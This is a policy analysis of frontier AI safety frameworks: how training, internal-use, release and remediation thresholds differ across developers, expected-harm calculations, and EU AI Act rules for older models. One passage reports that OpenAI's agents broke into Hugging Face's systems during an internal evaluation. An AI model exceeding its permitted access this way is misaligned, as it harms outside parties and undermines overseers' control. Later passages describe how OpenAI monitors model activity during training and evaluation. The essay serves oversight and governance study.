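Anthropic still has some firm plans, including one for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, it will keep its existing "ASL-3" protections or replace them with something at least as strong. The existing protections include filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security for the weights. Because the promise is about protecting models over time, it should cover released models as well as new ones.

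The plans for continued training are less strict. Anthropic's highest threshold concerns models that could automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years' progress happening in one, probably because AI is doing the research. If a normal year made training effectively nine times more powerful, a doubled year would make it about 81 times more powerful (9 × 9).

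At that point Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, pursue ambitious security research, and publish a "Risk Report" that at least one outside expert has reviewed. These plans do not include stopping training. A Risk Report is meant to show whether Anthropic believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. That is a matter of judgement, whereas the 2023 policy set a condition to meet. The company will also publicly grade itself against a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", whose goals it says are not hard commitments.

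### New controls on training in late 2026

OpenAI moved towards stricter rules for training six months after Anthropic relaxed its own. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to revise its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet published that revision when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model. It had rated earlier models no higher than High.

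A few weeks before, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, so no release decision would have prevented the attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable. It announced a short pause in some training, stronger barriers between models and the internet, and a plan to combine the safeguards for training and deployment in a revised Preparedness Framework.

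The post also describes a new monitoring rule for models at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) for these models, and all evaluations in which they use tools. For Astra, the new model that may be at the Critical level, it monitors every use that involves tools.

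Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to prove it a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This threshold is much lower than a finding that a model has reached Critical, but crossing it stops one activity rather than a whole programme. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

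By late September, OpenAI wanted written safety evidence before any leading reinforcement learning run could continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares this evidence to the safety case, a structured argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI and treats them as a goal. It was still developing a framework to turn the practice into rules.

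OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the clearest account of its stages. A model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment, with OpenAI "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage". In research, where staff know least about how the model will behave, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on isolating the model, with no live internet access during training. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on limits built into the product.

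This makes it harder to say that the rules are simply stricter for release than for training. A model in training at OpenAI may now behave worse than a released one, but it also has less freedom, and its controls are in some respects tighter than those customers encounter.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and Europe. It says only that risk assessment after deployment "may take place". When OpenAI published that document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

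### What the rules require at each stage

The table covers OpenAI's 2025 framework and its 2026 additions, version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, and the Google DeepMind and Meta rules as METR recorded them in December 2025. A dash means that METR does not compare that stage separately.

| Developer and level | Continued training | Internal use | Release | Models already released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
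| OpenAI, High | Security controls | For cyber abilities, safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | New assessment after some changes; review if safeguards seem to fail; no withdrawal level |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards required whatever the release plans | Adequate safeguards | As for High |
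| OpenAI, additions of 2026 | Isolation from the internet; monitoring of tool use | Safety review first; monitoring of all tool use | Safety review first | Monitoring in most settings |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Security for the weights | No separate rule in its table of thresholds | Filters, controlled access, continual testing | Protections at least as strong as today's; no withdrawal level in the table |
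| Anthropic, automated research | Logging of critical work; tests of behaviour; no instruction to stop | Same logging | Stronger internal testing for jailbreaks; reviewed Risk Report | No separate rule in its table of thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Security for the weights; conditions for halting | – | Deployment measures; conditions for halting | – |
| Meta, high and critical | Stop at critical if Meta cannot reduce the risk | – | Hold back at high | – |

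The last column is the weakest. Where companies have written anything about released models, they mostly commit to keep monitoring them or to maintain existing safeguards. These commitments are useful, because a filter that Anthropic has to keep effective will protect the public even if nobody retests the model behind it. But they do not settle what happens when a retest shows that an old model is more dangerous than its safeguards were designed for, which is the problem with Larch 4.

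### Two comparisons of twelve frameworks

Sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. METR, which introduced the idea in 2023 and so is not a detached observer, compared twelve policies and recorded which of nine elements each contained. All twelve described safeguards for deployment and eleven described security for model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds.

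Nine companies had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Based on METR's lists, six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

METR's counts, nine for release and eight for training, record whether a condition existed, not how severe the risk had to be before it applied. The similar totals therefore don't show that the thresholds are similar. OpenAI, which appears in both lists, holds up a release at its High level but stops training only at Critical. METR also counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

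None of METR's nine elements is a rule for withdrawing a model from use. The closest one covers halting deployment if dangerous abilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. The counts therefore do not measure how many companies have set a remediation level of any kind.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and their reasoning. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

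A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%. That figure is more informative than the median because at least one developer had already promised each practice it counts, so it doesn't depend on whether AI companies ought to resemble nuclear operators after only two years of writing such rules. The gap between the best combined score and the median was widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks, at 75% to 20%.

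Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The low scores are the most troubling result for two-level rules, because a company that has not stated how much risk it accepts from any model can hardly show that its training and release limits are consistent.

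The scores should be treated with some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments rather than conduct. A company that does more than it promises would score too low, and one that breaks its promises would score too high. They checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. Siméon Campos, a co-author, also led the earlier work from which the criteria came. Other experts might well have chosen different weights, though it seems unlikely that any reasonable weighting would turn a median of 18% into a good mark.

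### How much room companies should keep

One of the two main reasons companies give for keeping their commitments flexible is that they don't yet know enough to make detailed ones. Anthropic compared its first policy to building an aeroplane while flying it, and in 2026 it still could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed its thresholds, or which safeguards would be enough. A detailed promise made too early might commit a company to a useless test. For example, nobody would have gained from holding OpenAI to the method for scoring safeguards that it later discarded.

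The other reason is competition, and OpenAI made provision for it before Anthropic did. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

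Stelling and colleagues reply that when companies measure their risk against one another, standards can fall across the whole industry. OpenAI's last condition would slow such a decline, but not necessarily stop it. If a rival cut its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own and still be slightly more protective than the rival.

They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. As a result, outsiders cannot predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Some revisions had weakened earlier promises without a clear justification. The researchers accept that policies must change, but want companies to publish a record of each change and the reasons for it. OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's 2026 policy include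 change logs, and Anthropic explained the largest weakening of its commitments on the first page of the new text.

I find the argument from competition most convincing for continued training. If only one company stops training, it falls behind, and its rivals' models become no safer. The argument is weaker for a model that the company already sells. A filter or an identity check makes that model less convenient and may drive away some customers, but it does not delay the next model much, and it lowers the danger unless an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to be vague about when they would stop training, but much less reason to omit the threshold at which they would fix or withdraw a released model.

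## How the two levels can be calculated

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers moved from thresholds based on what a model can do towards explicit limits on how much harm it may cause, and in July 2026 one group attached dollar figures to that harm. None of this work appears to calculate separate levels for deployed and new systems, but it provides most of what a company needs to set a remediation level. The two levels can differ because of the cost of fixing a system that people depend on, or because of uncertainty about a system that nobody has used yet.

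### From capabilities to limits on risk

In 2024 several companies had thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it was unclear whether a system that stayed below them was safe enough. Koessler and colleagues advised companies to set these capability thresholds with the help of risk thresholds. Companies or regulators first choose a limit on risk. They then build a risk model, which traces how a system's abilities could lead to damage, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. They can use the same risk model to find which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

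A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize whatever risk its newest model carries. The company can also replace one safeguard with a better one, because the limit applies to the result, not the method. But a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates of its risk. Whoever sets the limit must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these choices.

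Researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI tested expert opinion in autumn 2024. They invited 379 experts to react to 98 statements, and 166 took part. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* reports average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
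| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should scrutinise a system further before deploying it if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants rejected a single risk threshold, which gives some support to having several levels, but none of the 98 statements covered whether deployed and new systems should face different ones. Almost a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Participants from outside the private sector leaned towards basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while private-sector participants were neutral (−0.08). The survey did not cover whether thresholds are a good tool, and its designers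 acknowledge that the questions may have suggested that they are.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) counted large-scale discrimination and economic disruption among the intolerable risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. They advised developers to leave a margin of safety for errors, and to judge whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" by comparing it with a suitable base case. They preferred setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now to setting better ones after harm has occurred. They also conceded that estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters may range too widely to give a usable threshold.

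Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, showed how the accepted likelihood of a harm could fall as the harm gets worse. In their example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. They would sort every system into a tier by its expected harm, and repeat this from before training until after release. A system like Larch 4 could then move into a stricter tier long after release, even if its weights hadn't changed.

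They thought cybersecurity was the most promising field for calculating the two levels. Investigators already record many attacks, so there is a baseline from before AI. Attackers will also probably break into weak systems before strong ones, so the smaller losses would give some warning of larger ones.

### The trouble with comparing a model to its predecessors

Many developers measure "marginal risk", the extra risk a model adds to some baseline, instead of stating an absolute limit. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model and a competitor's model.

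A baseline that moves with each release can hide a steady rise in danger, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose a company allows each new model to cause 20% more harm than the last. Each step looks small, but after five releases the permitted harm is about two and a half times the original level. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but their principle is that a new system may not add any risk, so the permitted level can't rise.

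The problem is worse under a two-level rule, because a lenient remediation level can be used to justify a lenient design level. If a regulator lets Larch 4 stay in use with a score of 34 out of 50, the system's owner can argue that Larch 5, which also scores 34, adds no risk. Both levels therefore need the same fixed reference point, such as the amount of cybercrime before generative AI.

Marginal risk contains one sound idea, which is that withdrawing a model prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This should count when estimating what a particular fix would achieve, but it is a poor reason to raise the limit.

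### Expected harm and the release factor

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out to find minimum thresholds that all the leading companies could share. For misuse, they calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack:

**expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success**

For each kind of attack, the calculation takes the difference in harm between a world with the AI model and a world without it, then adds up these differences. It multiplies the total by a release factor, which adjusts the harm for narrower or wider access. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own servers.

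The paper's worked example for cyberattacks assumes that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts. For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the paper starts with 50,000 attempts a year. It assumes that AI adds 10%, that each of the 5,000 extra attempts has a 60% chance of success, and that each success does $4 million in damage. The added damage comes to $12 billion a year. Phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords, does less damage per attack but happens far more often, and adds $19.2 billion.

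Ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion a year. The effect of the release factors is very large:

| How people get access | Release factor | Extra harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
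| Company staff only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure American lawmakers use to define a catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose because the law concerns a single incident, while the totals cover a year of mostly small ones. To bring the harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to hold exposure at about 1.5% of what public access allows.

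The numbers are illustrations. Anterola and colleagues call them "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own guesses, and say that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent checks. They took the yearly cost of cybercrime, $500 billion, from another study, which gives a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then chose figures for the ten kinds of attack that add up to $500 billion. The release factors have no source. The calculation also ignores AI's help to defenders, but even if defenders used AI to cancel all the extra harm from the simpler attacks, about $18 billion in extra harm would remain.

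In another respect, the total may be too low, because it counts only extra attempts and leaves out any help AI gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. The paper assumes a 12% success rate for the extra phishing attempts, compared with 10% for ordinary ones. If the success rate of the 80 million ordinary attempts also rose to 12%, phishing alone would cause another $16 billion of harm a year.

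A more serious weakness for deriving a capability threshold is that most of the estimated harm doesn't depend on the capability test. By the paper's figures, a model that completed the simulated attack twice in ten attempts would add $55.9 billion in harm, and one that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion. Both totals are far above $1 billion, so the formula can't justify setting the threshold at one score rather than another.

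Under the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, a model triggers stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of trials chosen in advance. They want the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky run. Under the method they name, however, a single success puts the lower end above zero and would trigger the rule. A regulator who wants more protection against luck would have to require two or three successes.

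This threshold applies to trained and deployed systems alike, but the release factor can still make a single limit on harm lead to different rules at different stages. With a limit of $1 billion, for example, a company could let its own staff use the Mythos-level model but could not release it to the public. A rule based on a system's age needs another justification, because Larch 4 and a publicly released Larch 5 would have the same release factor.

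### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars, and they do not reach a result. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their base rate is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such attacks succeed or how many people they kill, so there is no record to check estimates against. Cybercrime estimates may be poor, but researchers can correct them using data from new incidents.

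The researchers found no available test that covers the whole process, has been validated by independent groups, and leaves room for current models to score higher. Models do very well on questions about planning and background knowledge, but a real attack also requires materials and practical laboratory skill. An attacker has to get through every stage, so a large improvement in planning may change the overall chance of success very little. The researchers consider this reassurance temporary because automated laboratories and biological design software may weaken the practical barriers.

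Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people working without it, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

Once experts have supplied the missing estimates, Anterola and colleagues would like to simulate many possible attacks and trigger the safeguards if, for example, the chance of success doubled in at least a tenth of the simulations. The increase would have to come from the practical stages. Until those estimates are available, a two-level rule for biological risk has to use capability thresholds and expert judgement, and it would be falsely precise to claim that one level allows exactly half the risk of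 the other.

For AI that automates AI research, they base the threshold on the speed of progress instead of harm. It is met when progress is at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. By their reading of Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend. Such a threshold applies to a company's pace of development, so it cannot show whether an older model should face a different level from its successor.

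### A gap that comes from cost

Suppose a deployed model causes *H* dollars of harm a year. A fix would remove a share *r* of that harm for the *T* years that the model has left in service, so it would prevent *H* × *r* × *T* dollars of harm. If the fix costs *C*, including the value of the service that customers lose, it is worth making when

**H > C / (rT)**

The right-hand side is the remediation level. The figures that follow are invented and only illustrate how the formula works.

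Larch 4 will retire in six months, so *T* is 0.5 years. Repairing it would remove 80% of the harm and cost $50 million. Its remediation level is therefore 50 / (0.8 × 0.5), or $125 million a year. Larch 5 will be in service for eighteen months, and the same repair before release would cost $20 million. Its design level is 20 / (0.8 × 1.5), or about $17 million a year. Larch 5's limit is 7.5 times stricter because repairing Larch 4 would cost 2.5 times as much, and the repair to Larch 5 would be in use for three times as long.

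The gap depends on what makes up the $50 million. Suppose $20 million pays for engineering and customers lose $30 million of service over the six months, a rate of $60 million a year. Lost service and prevented harm both grow with the time the model stays in use, so time cancels out of that part of the formula. Lost service therefore adds $75 million to the remediation level whether Larch 4 runs for six months or six years. Only the $50 million that engineering adds to the level depends on the retirement date. So most of the leniency in this example comes from customers' dependence on the old model, and it should shrink as they move to a replacement.

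Customers may also be waiting for the new model. If repairing Larch 5 delayed its release and cost them $40 million in benefits, its total cost would be $60 million and its design level would rise to $50 million a year. A regulator who counts lost service for old models but ignores delay for new ones will overstate the gap between the two levels.

Basing the limit on a retirement date gives owners a reason to promise an early one. An owner who promises to retire Larch 4 in six months gets a limit of $125 million, but if it then runs for eighteen months, the correct limit would have been about $92 million. The higher limit should depend on a binding date, perhaps with the lower limit applying automatically if the owner postpones retirement.

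A company with a hosted model also has more than one possible fix, each with its own level. Suppose a filter costs $2 million and removes half of the harm. Adding it to Larch 4 is worthwhile once the harm exceeds $8 million a year, which is below the design level for Larch 5's full repair. (Adding it to Larch 5 would be worthwhile at about $3 million a year.) So a single remediation level of $125 million would let the owner of Larch 4 skip cheap measures that are clearly worthwhile. A better rule would require filters and access limits early, then apply the formula for the full repair to the remaining harm.

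Companies may also disagree about *r*. If half of the criminals who lose access to Larch 4 switch to a rival's model, the repair prevents only 40% of the harm, and the remediation level doubles to $250 million. The rival can make the same argument about Larch 4, and then neither company repairs anything. A regulator can avoid this by calculating *r* as if every company with a comparable model had to make the repair at the same time. A company that acts alone has a stronger case for counting the criminals who would switch.

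Cost can justify treating a model already in use differently from a new one only if the model's harm falls between the two levels. Very dangerous models are far above both. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculate for public access is more than 500 times the remediation level in the example.

### A gap that comes from measurement error

Now suppose a regulator sets the same limit for old and new models, $100 million of harm a year, and wants to be 95% confident that a model is below it. Nobody can observe the true harm directly, so the company has to estimate it. These estimates tend to be wrong by a factor, such as half or double, which makes the logarithm a convenient scale for measuring the error. A standard error of 0.7 in the natural logarithm means that about two-thirds of estimates fall between half and twice the true value.

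To leave a sufficient safety margin, the company must keep its estimate below the limit multiplied by *e* to the power of −1.645 × 0.7. (The 1.645 is the standard figure for 95% confidence in one direction.) The result is about 0.32, so the design level is 32% of the true limit, or $32 million. The level depends heavily on the error:

| Standard error of the logarithm | Highest estimate allowed under a true limit of $100 million |
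| --- | --- |
| 0.35 | $56 million |
| 0.7 | $32 million |
| 1.0 | $19 million |
| 1.4 | $10 million |

The value of 0.7 is also an illustration, but it is a reasonable starting point because it is the error implied by the range of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the yearly cost of cybercrime. The full error is probably larger. Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate of one kind of attack in two ways, and got 60% from the simulated network and 8.4% from multiplying the chances of the separate steps. They leave this sevenfold difference unresolved.

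An operating record could reduce the standard error for a deployed model. Before release, a company has to guess how many people will attempt an attack with the model's help and how well a test predicts success against real victims. After release, it can count the accounts it banned for misuse, the dangerous requests that got past its filters and the incidents that investigators traced to the model. If this evidence cut the standard error from 0.7 to 0.35, the highest permitted estimate would rise from $32 million to $56 million. The two levels would then differ by a factor of about 1.8, close to the factor of two in the European radon recommendation.

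Some uncertainty will remain however long the model is in use. Watching Larch 4 may tell us how often criminals use it, but not what cybercrime costs the world. If the estimate of each has an error of 0.7, the combined error is about 0.99, and the permitted estimate is 20% of the limit. Halving only the error about Larch 4 raises the permitted estimate to 28%. The gap between the two levels falls to a factor of 1.4, which a regulator might reasonably think too small to justify the trouble of having both.

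Giving a model already in use a different margin also requires a record of that use. Ziosi and colleagues report that little information is available after release, since companies disclose little about how people use their models and reporting to public AI incident databases is voluntary. A company that has not looked for misuse has learned little from its model's use, so its old model should get the same margin as a new one.

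Multiplying the gap from error by the gap from cost would be a mistake, because the cost formula balances average harm against average cost, while the safety margin protects a limit that the regulator does not want anyone to exceed. Uncertainty has a much smaller effect in a pure cost calculation. It raises the average harm above the middle estimate by 28% when the standard error is 0.7 and by 6% when it is 0.35, which would support a gap of only about 20%. A regulator therefore has to decide which of these two purposes the limit serves before choosing how much leniency to give for an operating record.

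### Catastrophes that nobody can reverse

A one-in-800 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster has an expected harm of $125 million. Under the cost formula, Larch 4 could carry that risk for its last six months, because $125 million is exactly its remediation level. The formula would treat ordinary fraud that costs $125 million every year the same way. Most people would not regard the two as equivalent, since a company can compensate the victims of fraud but nobody can undo a disaster that kills thousands. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions that involve high uncertainty and severe safety risks.

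An operating record provides little evidence about such events. If Larch 4 has run for fourteen months without a serious incident, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 2.6 serious incidents a year. No plausible period of service could show that the annual chance of a disaster is below one in 800.

Both arguments for leniency therefore fail for catastrophic harm. A sensible rule would cap the probability of such harm at the same level for old and new models, whatever the cost of compliance. American nuclear regulators similarly require every plant to provide "adequate protection". The rule could still set different levels below the cap for losses that a company can repair or repay.

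### Changing numbers of users

The harm in the formula depends on the number of attempts, which can rise suddenly, unlike the failure rate of an aircraft valve. The owner should estimate the harm over the rest of the model's service and recalculate when use changes sharply, for example after a price cut.

The number of ordinary users can also be misleading. If most of Larch 4's two million users move to Larch 5 but the criminals stay, Larch 4 does almost as much harm as before but provides much less total value to honest customers. The remediation level should then become stricter, because the company would give up less by repairing or withdrawing the model.

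A limit for each model also does not cap a company's total harm. A company that kept eight old models in service, each causing $125 million of harm a year, would comply with every limit and still cause $1 billion of harm a year. Caputo and colleagues similarly observe that discussion of the industry tends to focus on one company at a time, although society accepts the combined risk from all of them. A regulator could set a shared allowance for all of a company's old models, which would encourage the company to retire the most dangerous ones.

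### Abilities that people discover later

The safety margin calculation assumed that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But capability test results are usually too low, as Larch 4's were at its release. The UK institute's count for Mythos Preview rose from three complete attacks in ten attempts to six in a later evaluation, and the cyber scores that Anterola and colleagues cite kept improving as the computing budget grew, up to the largest budget tested.

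If the regulator expects later discoveries to double a model's harm, it should halve the permitted estimate, from 32% of the limit to 16%. This adjustment probably favours a stricter design level, because people will have eighteen months to discover what Larch 5 can do but only another six months with Larch 4, which testers and users have already explored for over a year.

The advantage disappears once someone finds a new technique that works on both models. Larch 4's fourteen-month operating record then reflects a less capable system than the one criminals can now use. Until the company has tested Larch 4 again with the new technique, that record should count for much less and the wider margin should apply.

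### Harm to people who gain nothing

The cost formula adds together losses to different people. A $30 million loss of service to Larch 4's customers raises the level of harm the company may leave in place, and that harm may fall on a hospital that has never used the model. Unlike the hospital's patients, who had no choice, the customers chose the product and can usually move to another one.

Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on total harm is based mainly on the principle of the greatest overall benefit, and that other principles can change the limit. Some rules accept a risk only if the people exposed to it have consented. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. An AI regulator could similarly set a separate limit on harm to essential services that is the same for old and new models.

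A regulator could also leave customers' losses out of *C* when most of the victims are outsiders. In the example, this would lower Larch 4's remediation level from $125 million to $50 million a year. It would not always be right, because some customers may run hospitals and depend on the model for care. But a company that wants the higher figure should have to show whose losses it is counting. Someone else should also check the calculation, since the company would be estimating both the cost of its own repair and the harm its product does to outsiders.

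## European law on models already on the market

The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. It came into effect in stages, and Article 111 sets different rules for products that were already on the market when each stage began. Some have to comply by a later date, and others never have to comply unless their owners redesign them. The article mostly gives older general-purpose models, such as Larch 4, more time to comply rather than a lower standard, and that time runs out in August 2027.

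### Article 111, paragraph by paragraph

In July 2026 the EU amended Article 111 of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that also delayed parts of the Act. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new wording beside the old.

Paragraph 1 covers AI components of the EU's large databases for border control, visas, asylum and criminal records. Components on the market before 2 August 2027 must comply with the Act by 31 December 2030.

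Paragraph 2 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. An existing system stays exempt unless its design changes significantly after a cut-off date, originally 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the cut-off to the date the high-risk rules begin. It also postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These changes gave companies another 16 or 24 months to put a system on the market and keep it exempt.

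According to the preamble to the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the exemption covers every unit of the same "type and model" once the first has lawfully reached the market. A company that sells its first recruitment tool in November 2027 could still sell identical copies in 2035 without certification. If the company significantly changes the design, the tool has to meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the rules.

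The preamble to the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". This is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. But an exempt system never had that assessment, so it may be hard to tell which later changes its provider had planned.

Public authorities get a shorter exemption. High-risk systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The Omnibus kept this date when it postponed the others, so a welfare office with an old system now has two years and eight months to comply after the new rules begin, instead of four years.

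Paragraph 3 applies to general-purpose models. A provider that put one on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, whether or not the model has changed. Anyone who releases a model later must comply from the start. The Omnibus did not alter this paragraph.

Paragraph 4, which the Omnibus added, covers systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Providers must mark the output so that other software can recognise it as artificial. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains, providers had to do this immediately for systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026, and had until 2 December 2026 for older ones. Four months is short compared with the two years allowed for models, but a provider can usually add marking to a hosted product without retraining the model.

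None of this delays the Act's prohibitions, which, like the cap on catastrophic harm in section 4, apply whatever a system's age. Most of them took effect in February 2025. On 2 December 2026 the EU added two more, against AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the new rules unintentionally if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards to prevent it. The provider of an old image generator therefore needs the same safeguards as the provider of a new one.

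### What owners of older models have to do

All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware.

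The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. If Larch 4 and Larch 5 were both above that line, they would be subject to the same duties, but Larch 4's provider could start complying two years after the rules began to apply.

The European Commission has also softened some of the duties themselves. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it interprets the Act and will enforce it. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines do not require a provider to retrain an older model, or make it unlearn something, if that is not feasible. If information is missing, the provider has to disclose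 and justify the gap.

Suppose the company behind Larch 4 collected web pages in 2023 and kept poor records of where they came from. It can't properly record the sources now, and retraining the model without the doubtful pages might cost nearly as much as building a new one. Instead of retraining, it would have to explain what is missing and why. Cost is a fair argument for leniency on records, but a weaker one on safety, because the company can still use filters and access limits. The concession on retraining does not remove the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

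The Commission seems to expect compliance to be slow at first. In the guidelines, as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, it says that providers "may face various challenges" in meeting the 2027 deadline. The Commission promised supervision that would be "collaborative, staged, and proportionate".

An old model might also leave the systemic-risk class before the deadline. The Act defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the level of ability required to change as models improve. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it is not among the most advanced "at the time of notification", but must supply evidence such as test scores. The provider cannot rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still poses systemic risk, which the provider must keep managing.

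A company that notified Larch 4 in 2027 might succeed with this argument, even though the model can do everything it could do in 2025. That would be reasonable if better defences had made those abilities less dangerous. But if the only change was that newer models had become more capable, the company would escape the safety duties even though Larch 4 was as dangerous as before. The fixed reference point proposed in section 4 would prevent this outcome.

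### When a changed model counts as new

A rule by age needs a way to tell an old product from a new one, and AI providers change their models constantly. The Act mentions that people may modify a model into a new one but, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes, it does not specify which changes are large enough. The Commission's guidelines fill the gap with two different answers, depending on who makes the change. (American laws use other triggers.)

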